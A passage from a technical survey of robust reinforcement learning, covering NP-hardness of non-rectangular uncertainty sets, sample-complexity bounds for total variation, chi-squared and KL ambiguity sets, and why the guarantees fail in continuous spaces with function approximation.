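Grand-Clément gives a proof, adapted from Goh and coauthors, that uses a map of $n$ towns linked by one-way roads. A traveller starts at home, and the controller, who has no decisions to make, earns 1 on each day the traveller is there. The adversary chooses the probabilities of taking each road, but the probabilities of arriving in any given town must sum to 1 across all the towns of departure. This constraint ties the states together, and it forces the traveller to return home within $n$ days on average. The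 lowest conceivable return is therefore

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma^n},$$

and the adversary can achieve it only if the traveller comes home exactly every $n$ days, after visiting every other town once. Computing the worst case would thus reveal whether such a round trip exists, which is a classic NP-hard problem. If the arrival probabilities didn't have to sum to 1, the adversary could usually just send the traveller into a loop that never leads home.

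### Shared factors

Goyal and Grand-Clément proposed a more structured way to tie states together. They write the transition law as a mixture of $r$ shared factors,

$$P(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{r} u_i(s,a)\, w_i(s'),$$

where the controller knows the weights $u_i$ and the adversary chooses each factor $w_i$, a law for the next state, from its own set. Changing one factor changes the transition law in every state that gives it weight.

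If rewards depend only on the current state and action, the worst version of a factor is the same for every state, because it always leads to the states with the lowest values. Dynamic programming then works. But *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that the more realistic factor-based set then gives the same answer as the smallest rectangular set that contains it.

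If rewards also depend on the next state, the states can disagree. Grand-Clément's notes report that evaluating a policy is then NP-hard even with a single factor, although the original papers claimed that factor-based sets were tractable. A short calculation shows where the difficulty comes from. With one factor $w$, the system draws every new state from the same law, so the expected reward on each step after the first is

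$$\sum_{s,s'} w(s)\,w(s')\,r(s,s').$$

Suppose some pairs of different states are linked, and the reward is 0 for a move between linked states and 1 for any other move. The minimum of the sum is then $1/k$, where $k$ is the size of the largest group of states that are all linked to one another. Finding that group is another standard NP-hard problem.

### Doing without dynamic programming

Li and colleagues mention recent methods that don't use dynamic programming equations. One natural approach is to adjust the adversary's kernel directly, in whatever direction lowers the return. Because the return isn't convex in the kernel, this search can miss the worst one.

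Another approach is to change the objective. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) studies an adversary that fixes one kernel from an arbitrary set and a controller with full memory, judged by its long-run average reward. This average ignores anything lost during a finite learning period, so a controller that can recover from its experiments can learn without lowering its average reward. Ties between states can then help the controller, since what it observes in one state is evidence about the others. The trader, for example, learns about the weather on both kinds of day.

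### Is rectangularity realistic?

In some problems, it is reasonable to treat the uncertainty in each state or action separately. Wang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car at a junction, where turning left, turning right and going straight lead to different surroundings. Errors in transition frequencies are also roughly independent if the modeller estimates them from separate records for each state. And if the transition law can change every day, ties between states may have no effect. A trader may then get dry weather on umbrella days and wet weather on ice-cream days, in which case 3 is the correct floor.

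For a robot with one unknown friction coefficient, rectangularity is mainly a computational convenience. It allows the friction to be high while the arm lifts and low while it brakes, which no real joint would do. Choosing a more realistic set doesn't avoid this if the modeller then solves the usual equation. Li and colleagues explain that any method based on the dynamic programming equation in effect replaces the chosen set with a convex, rectangular one.

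Because the rectangular set contains the realistic one, it still gives a valid lower bound on the worst-case return, though the bound may be too low. If a direct search misses the worst kernel, the bound it reports is too high. This is a good reason for anyone who needs a guarantee to compute with the rectangular set, even when nobody thinks it is realistic.

If the states share only one or two unknown parameters, the engineer can also check how much caution the rectangular set has added. She evaluates the rectangular policy at a hundred friction values across the plausible range and notes the lowest return. Each of these is an ordinary policy evaluation, and because the return changes continuously with the kernel, a fine enough grid comes close to the true worst case. The NP-hardness results don't apply here because they concern sets with many unknowns. If the lowest return is far above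 the rectangular floor, as 4.89 is above 3 for the trader, the policy is safer than guaranteed, and a less cautious policy may do better.

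## How much data does a robust policy need when states and actions are finite?

A learner has to estimate the nominal model from samples, and any error in the estimate moves the centre of the ambiguity set.

Most guarantees assume a generative model, a simulator that samples the next state for any state and action. The learner samples $N$ next states for each of the $|S||A|$ state-action pairs, uses the observed frequencies as the nominal kernel, and centers the ball on that kernel. It then runs robust value iteration, which applies the robust Bellman equation repeatedly, starting from zero. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the error is at most 10 at the start and below 0.01 after 66 passes.

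These passes use no new samples, so the cost in data is $N|S||A|$. The sample complexity is the value this product must reach for the learned policy to be $\varepsilon$-optimal with high probability. A policy is $\varepsilon$-optimal if its robust value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible in every state. For ordinary learning, without an adversary, the answer is

$$\frac{|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$$

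up to constants and logarithms, and no method can do better. Sampling errors shrink as $1/\sqrt N$, so halving $\varepsilon$ takes four times the data. The horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears because an error in one transition probability affects every later step. With a discount factor of 0.99 and $\varepsilon = 1$, the formula gives a million samples per pair, or 500 million for the workshop with 50 waiting-time intervals and 10 service rates. The missing constants make such figures useful for comparisons and not for budgets.

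### From the first bounds to matching ones

Early robust bounds were much larger. The first bound for KL balls contained a factor of $e^{1/(1-\gamma)}$, which is about $10^{43}$ for a discount factor of 0.99. For total variation balls of radius $\delta$, Yang and colleagues (2022) proved a bound of $|S|^2|A|/(\delta^2(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$ samples, and Panaganti and Kalathil (2022) removed the factor of $1/\delta^2$. That factor was clearly a flaw of the proof, because it makes the bound go to infinity as the ball shrinks, even though the problem approaches ordinary, non-robust reinforcement learning.

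Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, removed the extra factor of $|S|$ as well. The difficulty is that the computed values depend on the same samples as the estimated kernel. Their proof compares these values with those from an auxiliary model that leaves out part of the data. For total variation, with $0<\delta<1$, $\gamma \ge 1/4$ and $\varepsilon \le 1/\sqrt{\max\{1-\gamma,\delta\}}$, robust value iteration finds an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy with probability at least $1-\eta$ if

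$$N|S||A| \ \ge\ \frac{C\,|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^2\max\{1-\gamma,\delta\}\,\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{|S||A|N}{(1-\gamma)\eta},$$

where $C$ is a constant. They also prove a lower bound of the same form without the logarithm. With fewer samples than that, any method fails with probability at least 1/8 on one of two problems that they construct.

For the chi-squared divergence, defined without the factor of one half, the corresponding condition covers every $\delta > 0$ and every $\varepsilon \le 1/(1-\gamma)$:

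$$N|S||A| \ \ge\ \frac{C\,|S||A|\,(1+\delta)}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{|S||A|N}{\eta}.$$

The lower bound equals the ordinary rate for $\delta < (1-\gamma)/4$. For larger radii it is proportional to

$$\frac{|S||A|\,\delta}{\min\{1,\,(1-\gamma)^4(1+\delta)^4\}\,\varepsilon^2},$$

which matches the upper bound when $\delta$ is near 1. The table drops constants and logarithms and gives samples per state-action pair for $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 1$.

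| Problem | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Total variation, radius 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Total variation, radius 0.1 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Total variation, radius 0.5 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Chi-squared, radius 0.04 | 3.4 million | 104 million |
| Chi-squared, radius 1 | 6.3 million | 200 million |

The remaining gap at a chi-squared radius of 1 is a constant factor of 32 that doesn't grow with the horizon.

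### Why one ball helps and the other hurts

In a total variation ball, the adversary can always keep a fraction $1-\delta$ of the nominal law and send the rest to the worst state. If $M$ and $m$ are the highest and lowest robust values, no state can therefore be worth more than $1+\gamma[(1-\delta)M+\delta m]$. Applying this to the best state and rearranging gives

$$M - m \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}.$$

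With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the robust values differ by at most 9.2, while ordinary values can differ by up to 100. An error in a probability has less effect when the values are closer together. In the proof by Shi and colleagues, the number of samples per pair is proportional to $(M-m)/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2)$. Setting $M-m$ to $1/(1-\gamma)$ gives the ordinary rate, and setting it to $1/\delta$ gives the smaller rate.

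The claim that robust learning is easier depends on measuring $\varepsilon$ in absolute terms. When the radius is 0.1, an error of 1 is a hundredth of the ordinary range but about a tenth of the robust range. Reducing the error to a hundredth of the robust range requires $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 10 million samples per pair, ten times what ordinary learning needs for the same relative error.

A chi-squared adversary magnifies rare events. Suppose a machine earns 1 a day until it breaks down for good, which happens with probability $q$ each day. With a discount factor of 0.99, its value is $1/(1-0.99(1-q))$. At $q = 0.01$ this is about 50, and an error of 0.0004 in $q$ changes it by about 1. Estimating $q$ with a standard error of 0.0004 takes about 62,000 observed days.

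With a chi-squared radius of 1, the adversary raises a nominal breakdown probability $p$ to $p+\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. For a machine that breaks down one day in 10,000, the worst-case probability is about 0.01. Near $p = 0.0001$, the worst case magnifies an error in $p$ about 51 times, so the learner needs about 1.6 million days of data. A total variation adversary with a radius of 0.1 adds 0.1 to $p$, which doesn't magnify errors. If $p$ is 0.01, the robust value is about 8.4 and about 50 days of data are enough. The general bound gives a smaller saving because it must hold for every problem of the same size.

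### KL balls and rare transitions

KL adversaries also magnify rare events, so KL bounds usually contain the smallest positive nominal probability, $p_\wedge$. The best earlier bound was proportional to $|S||A|/(p_\wedge(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, replace it, for radii up to 1, with

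$$\frac{|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}\left(\min\Bigl\{e^{2\delta/p_\wedge},\ 1+\tfrac{2\sqrt\delta}{p_\wedge},\ \tfrac{2}{p_\wedge}\Bigr\}+\frac{\sqrt\delta}{1-\gamma}\right),$$

again up to logarithms. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\varepsilon = 1$, $p_\wedge = 0.1$ and a radius of 0.02, this is about 16 million samples per pair, where the earlier bound gave a billion. The matching lower bound is about 2 million. For very small radii the new bound reduces to the ordinary rate, as it should. The paper also quotes sharper chi-squared bounds than those in the table, which put the requirement between 5 and 21 million at a radius of 0.04.

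At a KL radius of $\log(1/p_\wedge)$ or more, the adversary can put all the probability on the worst of the possible next states. The learner then needs to know only which next states are possible, not how likely each one is, so about $|S||A|/p_\wedge$ samples are enough for any target accuracy. If the rarest transition has probability 0.01, 459 samples of its state-action pair leave a chance of less than 1% of missing it.

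The upper and lower bounds are further apart than the paper's introduction claims. The introduction says the ratio between them is at most on the order of $\max\{1/(1-\gamma),\,(1-\gamma)/p_\wedge\}$, which is 1,000 for $\gamma = 0.99$ and $p_\wedge = 10^{-5}$. But for a radius just under 0.01, the paper's own comparison gives a ratio of about 10,000.

### Randomised policies and long-run averages

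All these results concern SA-rectangular sets. Under S-rectangular sets the learner has to consider randomised policies, and the first proofs paid for this with a factor of $|S|^2|A|^2$ for KL and $|S|^2|A|^3$ for chi-squared. For KL and $f_k$ balls with a shared budget in each state, Li and colleagues bound the samples needed to estimate the optimal robust value by

$$\frac{|S||A|}{p_\wedge(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2},$$

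up to logarithms. In the workshop, the dependence on states and actions falls from 250,000 to 500 for KL. The result assumes a generative model but holds for every positive radius and allows rewards that depend on the next state, as inventory models require. The abstract omits the factor $1/p_\wedge$, which can be large. The word "near-optimal" in the title refers to the dependence on $|S|$, $|A|$ and $\varepsilon$, since no known lower bound matches the other factors.

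For systems that run indefinitely, *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026) studies the average reward per step. Previous guarantees required every policy to mix the states in some way, for instance by eventually visiting all of them. For KL and $f_k$ balls, Lu and colleagues assume only that the nominal model is weakly communicating and that the radius is small enough to prevent the adversary from suppressing a transition. In a weakly communicating model, the controller can get from any state to any other under some policy, apart from states that every policy eventually leaves for good. Total variation and Wasserstein balls of any positive radius need neither condition, because the adversary can move the system between any two states.

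Their method solves a discounted problem with a discount factor close to 1. Estimating the best robust average takes about $|S||A|D^2/(p_\wedge\varepsilon^2)$ samples, where $D$ is the most that the starting state can change long-run total reward. Finding an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy takes $1/p_\wedge$ times as many. With $D = 10$, $p_\wedge = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the two tasks take about 100,000 and a million samples per state-action pair. For total variation with a radius of 0.1, an earlier bound by Yang and colleagues (2026) gives only 2,000 per pair, but it assumes that every policy leads to a single recurring group of states. That bound doesn't contain $p_\wedge$, so part of the difference may come from using one proof for all four kinds of ball.

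### Why one sample gives the wrong worst case

Q-learning stores a number $Q(s,a)$ for each state-action pair instead of an estimated kernel. This number estimates the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and the best actions afterwards. After each transition to a state $s'$, Q-learning moves $Q(s,a)$ a small step towards $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$. This works for the ordinary problem because the targets are correct on average, so their errors cancel over time.

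In a robust problem, the errors don't cancel. In the three-state example, where the next state is worth 0, 5 or 10, a learner who has seen one sample can only center the ball on that outcome. For KL and $f_2$, the ball then contains only the distribution that puts all its probability on that outcome, so the estimated worst case is the outcome itself. These estimates average 7.5, the nominal mean, while the true worst cases are 6.81 and 6.83. A Q-learning algorithm that used such targets would learn the ordinary, non-robust values.

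Other balls give a smaller bias. The single-sample estimates average 6.75 instead of 6.5 for the total variation ball, and 7.05 instead of 7.0 for the Wasserstein ball. All these averages are too high because each dual formula is a maximum of convex functions of the nominal law, and noise in the input of a convex function raises its average output.

More samples per estimate reduce the bias. With two, the $f_2$ estimates average 7.17. A multilevel estimator removes the rest by adding a random correction. It draws a level $j = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ with probability $p_j$, requests $2^{j+1}$ next states for the same pair, and computes

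$$\hat v(\text{first sample})+\frac{1}{p_j}\Bigl[\hat v(\text{all samples})-\tfrac12\hat v(\text{first half})-\tfrac12\hat v(\text{second half})\Bigr],$$

where $\hat v$ is the worst case over the ball around the listed samples. The bracket's average is the change in the average estimate when the sample size doubles. Dividing by $p_j$ makes the average of the whole expression equal to the sum of these changes over all levels, added to the single-sample average. In the example the sum starts at 7.5, the first change is −0.33, and the total converges to 6.83. If $p_j$ is proportional to $2^{-1.5j}$, an estimate takes 4.4 samples on average. Its variance is also finite if the worst case varies smoothly with the nominal law, although an occasional estimate needs thousands of samples.

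Unbiased targets can still be noisy, especially when some transitions are rare. Wang and colleagues list bounds for KL methods that don't store a kernel. The first grows as $1/(p_\wedge^6(1-\gamma)^5)$, and a later one grows as $1/(p_\wedge^3(1-\gamma)^5)$. Variance reduction, which measures changes from a reference estimate based on a large batch, lowers the later bound to $1/(p_\wedge^3(1-\gamma)^4)$. With $p_\wedge = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, this reduced bound is $10^{11}$ samples per state-action pair, thousands of times more than the best bound for a stored kernel.

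The multilevel estimator needs several next states sampled from the same state-action pair, which a simulator can supply but a robot in operation can't. A single-trajectory method instead updates its estimates a little at each visit to a pair. For a KL ball, it stores the dual variable $\lambda$ for each pair, along with running averages of $e^{-V/\lambda}$ and $Ve^{-V/\lambda}$, where $V$ is the value of the observed next state. These averages determine the slope of the dual objective, so the method can adjust $\lambda$ slightly and then move $Q(s,a)$ towards the resulting worst-case value. The averages use the largest steps and $Q$ the smallest, so each quantity nearly settles before the slower ones change much. This argument proves convergence in the limit if the trajectory keeps visiting every pair, but it doesn't by itself show how many samples are needed.

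One ambiguity set lets the adversary replace a fixed fraction $R$ of the nominal law $p$ with any law. The worst-case expected value is then $(1-R)\,\mathbb{E}_p[V]+R\min V$, which is linear in $p$, so one sample gives an unbiased estimate of it.

### Learning from records

Without a simulator, a learner may have only records produced by an earlier policy, which may never have tried some actions. The simplest assumption, uniform coverage, is that every state-action pair makes up at least a fraction $\mu_{\min}$ of the records. Shi and colleagues find that $1/\mu_{\min}$ then replaces $|S||A|$ in their bounds. In the workshop, both equal 500 if the records cover all pairs evenly. If the rarest pair appears only once in 100,000 records, the bounds require 200 times as much data.

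Partial coverage is a weaker requirement, under which the data for an ordinary problem need to cover only the state-action pairs that a good policy visits. A robust learner also needs data on the pairs that this policy would visit under other transition laws in the ambiguity set. Data from smooth operation may therefore be enough to learn an ordinary policy but lack the states that matter after a shift, such as very long queues.

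### States that training never shows

An online learner chooses its own actions but may still be unable to collect the data it needs, as Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) prove in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*. In their example, a system has a good state with reward 1 and a bad state with reward 0. Each episode has three steps and starts in the good state, which the system never leaves during training. In the bad state, one action returns the system to the good state with high probability and the other with low probability, but the learner doesn't know which is which.

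A total variation adversary of radius $\delta$ sends the system to the bad state with probability $\delta$, so the robust value depends on the action taken there, but the learner never sees that state in training. If the two actions have return probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 and the radius is 0.1, the wrong action loses $0.1\times0.7 = 0.07$ per episode. Choosing between them by coin toss loses 0.035 on average, and no amount of training reduces this loss. With a generative model, the learner could find the better action from a few dozen samples at the bad state. The paper chains such examples over $H$ steps to show that the total loss after $K$ episodes can grow in proportion to $\delta HK$.

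Making the bad state barely reachable doesn't help much. If the system reaches it with probability $2^{-H}$, that probability is about one in a billion for episodes of length $H = 30$. KL balls have the same problem, even though they exclude impossible transitions. A radius of 0.02 lets the adversary raise a probability of one in a billion to about 0.0015.

Lu and colleagues recover a positive result for total variation by assuming that the lowest robust value is zero. The adversary then sends probability to a state where nothing the controller does can earn any worst-case reward, so there is nothing to learn there. The rest of the worst case involves only transitions that training can show. Their algorithm adds a bonus to the value of rarely tried actions and needs about

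$$\min\{H,1/\delta\}\,\frac{H^2|S||A|}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, so a larger radius again reduces the data requirement. The assumption is natural when failure is permanent, as with a robot that falls over, and the paper applies it to inventory with an absorbing emergency state. A modeller can't make it true by adding an artificial failure state, though, because a total variation adversary would use that state and lower the robust value of every policy.

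For other balls, He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, measure the difficulty with a ratio $C$. It is the largest ratio, over all policies, steps and states, of how often a policy visits a state under its worst-case law to how often it visits that state in training. For total variation, KL and chi-squared balls, their algorithm's total loss grows as $\sqrt{CK}$, and they prove that no algorithm can improve on this dependence. They also construct problems where $C = 2^{2|A|}$, which is about a million for ten actions.

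A learner can't calculate $C$ in advance, because that requires information about states it rarely visits. If a simulator can start from any chosen state, using that ability is safer than assuming $C$ is small.

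## Why do the finite-space guarantees fail to carry over to continuous spaces?

A waiting time, a share price or the angle of a robot's joint can take any value in a range. The number of states $|S|$ is then infinite, so a sample bound proportional to $|S||A|$ is also infinite and gives no guarantee. But this gap concerns only learning, and mathematicians have known for more than twenty years that the robust problem itself is well defined in continuous spaces.

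### Which part of the theory stayed finite

Wang and colleagues prove that the robust Bellman equations for the aware and the unaware adversary each have exactly one bounded, continuous solution when the states, actions and noise values belong to Polish spaces, which are complete, separable metric spaces such as finite sets, intervals and ordinary $d$-dimensional space. The reward must be bounded, and both the reward and $f$ must be uniformly continuous.

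As in the finite case, each application of the Bellman equation multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. The continuous proof must also show that the result is a function that the next application can integrate. Continuity ensures this because nearby states lead to nearby next states for every value of the noise. Their expected next values therefore differ only slightly under any noise law, and so do their worst-case values.

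González-Trejo, Hernández-Lerma and Hoyos-Reyes published robust Bellman equations for general spaces in 2002. According to Wang and colleagues, such a theory can assume growth conditions instead of a bounded reward, and semicontinuity, which permits some jumps, instead of uniform continuity. A workshop with real-valued waiting times therefore has a well-defined robust value, but the existence theory doesn't provide a way to find that value from samples.

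The theory of robust reinforcement learning is mostly confined to finite problems. *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal, 2025) describes the field as largely limited to the tabular setting, much as Li and colleagues do. The theory of ordinary reinforcement learning has a similar restriction. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) devotes most of its book-length treatment to ordinary finite problems, and reports that even there the sharp limits on sample size were settled only very recently.

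Some guarantees now exist for continuous spaces, but each needs an assumption that the finite theory does without. Wang and colleagues bound the data needed when $f$ is known. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) assumes a low "robust BE dimension", which roughly measures how often a learner's estimates can fail in a new situation after passing every earlier test. *Robust Actor-Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty* (2026) gives finite-sample bounds for neural networks.

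Some work aimed at continuous problems also defines the state space as a finite set, including *Scaling Up Robust MDPs using Function Approximation* (Tamar, Mannor and Xu, 2014) and *Natural Actor-Critic for Robust Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). Both papers propose methods meant to remain practical when that set is enormous, and test them on systems with continuous states.

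### What no method can avoid

Some obstacles would stop any method that makes the same assumptions, while others stop only current methods. The factor $|S|$, the number of states, is unavoidable under those assumptions because it appears in the lower bounds as well as the upper ones. Without some link between states, what a robot does at a joint angle of 30.00 degrees is no evidence about what it does at 30.01, and no finite amount of data covers every angle. Ordinary reinforcement learning has the same lower bound, so the adversary does not cause this obstacle.

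*Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Panaganti and Kalathil, 2021) gave an early robust bound that contains $|S|^2$. Such higher powers of $|S|$ came from the proof technique, and later proofs removed them. The paper left function approximation to future work.

The weakest assumption that links states is smoothness, meaning that nearby states have similar values. It justifies dividing the space into cells and treating each cell as one state. If every coordinate runs from 0 to 1 and the cells are 0.1 wide, $d$ dimensions require $10^d$ cells. A queue described by one waiting time needs 10 cells, while a drone described by three position and three velocity coordinates needs a million. With 10 actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and a target error of 1, the ordinary rate from the previous section gives 1,000 samples per state-action pair, or 10 billion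 samples for the drone.

A cell of this width is also fairly coarse. Replacing a state by the centre of its cell moves each coordinate by up to 0.05. If the robust value changes by at most 1 when every coordinate moves by 1, the resulting errors can add up to

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.05}{1-0.9} = 0.45.$$

Halving this error requires halving the width of the cells, which multiplies their number by $2^d$. Halving the sampling error requires four times as many samples in each cell. Halving both errors therefore multiplies the data required by $2^{d+2}$, which is 256 for the drone.

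Neural networks are subject to the same growth if the value function is assumed only to be smooth. In *Robust Actor-Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty*, the squared error of the value estimate falls as $n^{-2/(d+2)}$ with $n$ samples, up to logarithmic factors, so halving the error itself takes $2^{d+2}$ times the data, exactly as for the grid. No method can achieve a faster rate for estimating an arbitrary function from noisy values when only its steepness is limited. Doing better requires a stronger assumption, for example that a few known features describe the value function.

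KL balls have a second problem with small cells. Many of their bounds contain $1/p_\wedge$, where $p_\wedge$ is the smallest positive nominal probability. If the next state is spread evenly over $10^d$ cells, then $p_\wedge = 10^{-d}$, and a bound proportional to $|S|/p_\wedge$ grows as $10^{2d}$. In three dimensions, $|S|$ is a thousand and $|S|/p_\wedge$ is a million. Even without the factor $|S|$, the bound grows to infinity as the cells shrink.

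In a continuous space, a KL ball around the observed frequencies also cannot serve as a confidence region for the true distribution. A finite sample misses almost all the possible outcomes of a continuous distribution, so the true distribution lies outside every such ball. The estimated robust value can still converge to the correct value, because the dual formula uses only averages over the nominal distribution.

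### A worst case for every state and action

Robust value iteration solves the adversary's problem once for every state-action pair in every pass. The workshop with 500 pairs needs 33,000 solutions in 66 passes, and the drone's grid with 10 actions needs 660 million. Zhou and colleagues say that a separate dual variable for each state is prohibitive when the state space is large.

Ambiguity sets that need no dual variable can be just as hard to handle. If the adversary may replace a fixed fraction of the nominal distribution with any other distribution, the worst case depends on the lowest value anywhere in the state space. That minimum is trivial to find in a finite list of values, but hard to find when the value function is a neural network over a six-dimensional space.

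Having to solve a separate dual problem for every state-action pair is a technical obstacle that function approximation can overcome. If the best dual variable changes gradually between neighbouring states, the learner can represent it as a function of the state and action. Satheesh and colleagues train a network to supply the dual variable for a KL ball, and *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* fits one dual function by minimising an average loss over the data. This works because choosing the best function over all pairs is equivalent to choosing the best number separately for each pair, provided the family of functions is rich enough.

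Errors in the fitted function also make the estimate of the worst-case value too low rather than too high, because every choice of the dual variable gives a lower bound, and the highest of these bounds is the exact worst case. Sampling error can still push the estimate upwards, and a function fitted to do well on average over state-action pairs may be poor in states that the data rarely contain.

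### Mixed actions on a continuum

Against an unaware adversary, the controller may have to randomise. With finitely many actions, its rule in each state is a list of $|A|$ probabilities. If the workshop manager can choose any service rate between 0.1 and 1, the rule is a probability distribution over an interval, and the learner has to search over all such distributions in every state. Wang and colleagues' learning bounds allow a continuum of actions when the adversary is aware, but assume finitely many when it is unaware.

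When the noise takes only $m$ values, the search can be limited to mixtures of at most $m$ actions, provided a best mixture exists. Each action gives a list of $m$ payoffs, one for each value of the noise, and a random choice of action averages these lists. A best average lies on the boundary of the set of all averages, and any boundary point in $m$ dimensions is an average of at most $m$ of the original lists. The shopkeeper facing high or low demand, for example, never needs to mix more than two order sizes, even if she can order any quantity.

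The remaining task is to find those few actions, which may differ from state to state. When the reward plus the discounted next value is concave in the action, one action is enough. With continuous noise and no concavity, the argument does not limit how many actions the mixture may need. Proving such a limit would require other assumptions, but no known result rules it out.

### Fitting the equation by regression

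A natural way to fit a value function with features or a neural network is to minimise the average squared Bellman residual over the data, where the residual in a state is the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation. In a non-robust problem with a fixed policy and a linear model, the residual is a linear function of the weights. The average squared residual is therefore convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

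The robust residual isn't linear in the weights, because the worst-case transition law changes with them. Li and colleagues cite the resulting lack of convexity as one reason regression breaks down. For example, suppose state $s$ gives a reward of 0.9 and leads to $a$ or $b$, whichever the adversary chooses. States $a$ and $b$ give rewards of 1 and −1, and both end the episode. The model has a single weight $w$ and assigns values of 0, $w$ and $-w$ to $s$, $a$ and $b$. With a discount factor of 0.9, the correct robust values are 0, 1 and −1, which the model matches exactly at $w = 1$.

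The adversary always picks the lower of $w$ and $-w$, which is $-|w|$. The residual at $s$ is therefore $0.9|w| - 0.9$, and it vanishes at $w = -1$ as well as at $w = 1$. If 80% of the data come from $s$ and 10% from each of the others, the average squared residual is

$$0.648\,(|w|-1)^2 + 0.2\,(w-1)^2.$$

This curve has a second, false minimum at $w \approx -0.53$. A learner that starts with a negative weight and takes small downhill steps ends up there and ranks $b$ above $a$. If $a$ and $b$ were equally likely and there were no adversary, the curve would have a single minimum.

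The objective can also have kinks where the worst-case law changes, and its slope is undefined at those points. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (2021) replaces a maximum inside the robust Bellman equation with a smooth approximation so that gradient methods can run. Smoothing makes the slope defined everywhere, but it would not remove a false minimum as deep as the one above.

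### How least squares can undo the contraction

The usual alternative to minimising is to iterate. The learner starts with some weights, computes the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, and fits the features to the result by least squares, which projects it onto the values that the features can express. Temporal-difference learning is built on this process. For a fixed policy in an ordinary problem, the process converges if the data come from running that policy, but with an adversary it can diverge.

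A problem with two states and one action is enough to show this. Every reward is zero, so the correct value is zero in both states. The features are 1 and 2, so a weight $w$ gives the values $w$ and $2w$. The nominal kernel leads to each state with probability 0.5 from either state, the least-squares weights are equal, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the Bellman step produces targets $y_1$ and $y_2$, the new weight is

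$$w' = \frac{y_1 + 2y_2}{5}.$$

Under the nominal kernel, the expected next value is $1.5w$ and both targets are $0.9 \times 1.5w = 1.35w$. The new weight is $3 \times 1.35w/5 = 0.81w$, so the weight shrinks to zero with repeated updates.

Now suppose the weight is negative and the adversary can choose the next state freely. It always chooses state 2, which has the lower value. Both targets become $0.9 \times 2w = 1.8w$, and the new weight is $3 \times 1.8w/5 = 1.08w$. A weight of −1 reaches −2 after nine steps and −10 after thirty. The weight diverges even though the features can represent the correct values exactly, with $w = 0$. If the starting weight is positive, the adversary chooses state 1 and the weight is multiplied by 0.54 at each step, so a trial run started there would not reveal the divergence.

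Each half of the iteration is harmless on its own. The robust Bellman step never increases the largest error, and the projection never increases the root-mean-square error. But each of them can increase the other's measure:

| Error, in multiples of $\lvert w\rvert$ | Before | After the Bellman step | After the projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 2 | 1.8 | 2.16 |
| Root mean square | 1.58 | 1.8 | 1.71 |

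The ordinary iteration converges because its Bellman step also shrinks the root-mean-square error, as long as the learner weights the states by how often the nominal system visits them. An adversary sends the system to different states from those in the data, which is why *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* describes every robust evaluation as "off-transition-kernel". Because of this mismatch, the robust Bellman step may no longer shrink the error under that weighting. Roy, Xu and Pokutta, in *Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch* (2017), say it isn't clear which weighting would restore the contraction, and they prove contraction only under conditions on the discount factor.

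A smaller ambiguity set slows the growth. In a total variation ball of radius $\delta$, the adversary can raise the probability of state 2 from 0.5 to $0.5 + \delta$, and a negative weight is multiplied at each step by

$$0.54\,(1.5 + \delta) = 0.81 + 0.54\,\delta.$$

This exceeds 1 when $\delta$ is above about 0.35. With a discount factor of 0.99, the limit falls to about 0.18.

### The density-ratio condition

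Tamar and colleagues gave a condition under which the projected iteration always converges. Let $\hat P$ be the kernel that generates the data. For some $\beta < 1$, every kernel $P$ in the ambiguity set must satisfy

$$\gamma P(x' \mid x) \le \beta \hat P(x' \mid x)$$

for all states $x$ and $x'$, with the policy's action taken in each state. The adversary may therefore not make any transition more than $1/\gamma$ times as likely as it is in the data.

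This condition is enough because it makes each robust Bellman step shrink the root-mean-square difference between any two value functions $y$ and $z$. Suppose the step gives $y$ the higher result at $x$, and let $P$ be the worst law for $z$ there. The worst case for $y$ is at most its expected value under $P$, so the two results differ by at most $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_P|y-z|$. The condition bounds this by $\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}|y-z|$, an average under the kernel that produced the data. Averaging under that kernel doesn't increase the root-mean-square difference, so each step multiplies it by at most $\beta$. The projection doesn't increase it either, so the final error is at most $1/(1-\beta)$ times the error of the best fit that the features allow.

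In the two-state problem, the largest likelihood ratio is $1 + 2\delta$, which is below $1/0.9$ only if $\delta$ is below about 0.056. Yet the iteration converges for radii up to six times as large. The error bound is also weak near this limit. At $\delta = 0.05$, $\beta$ is 0.99 and the bound allows an error up to 100 times that of the best fit.

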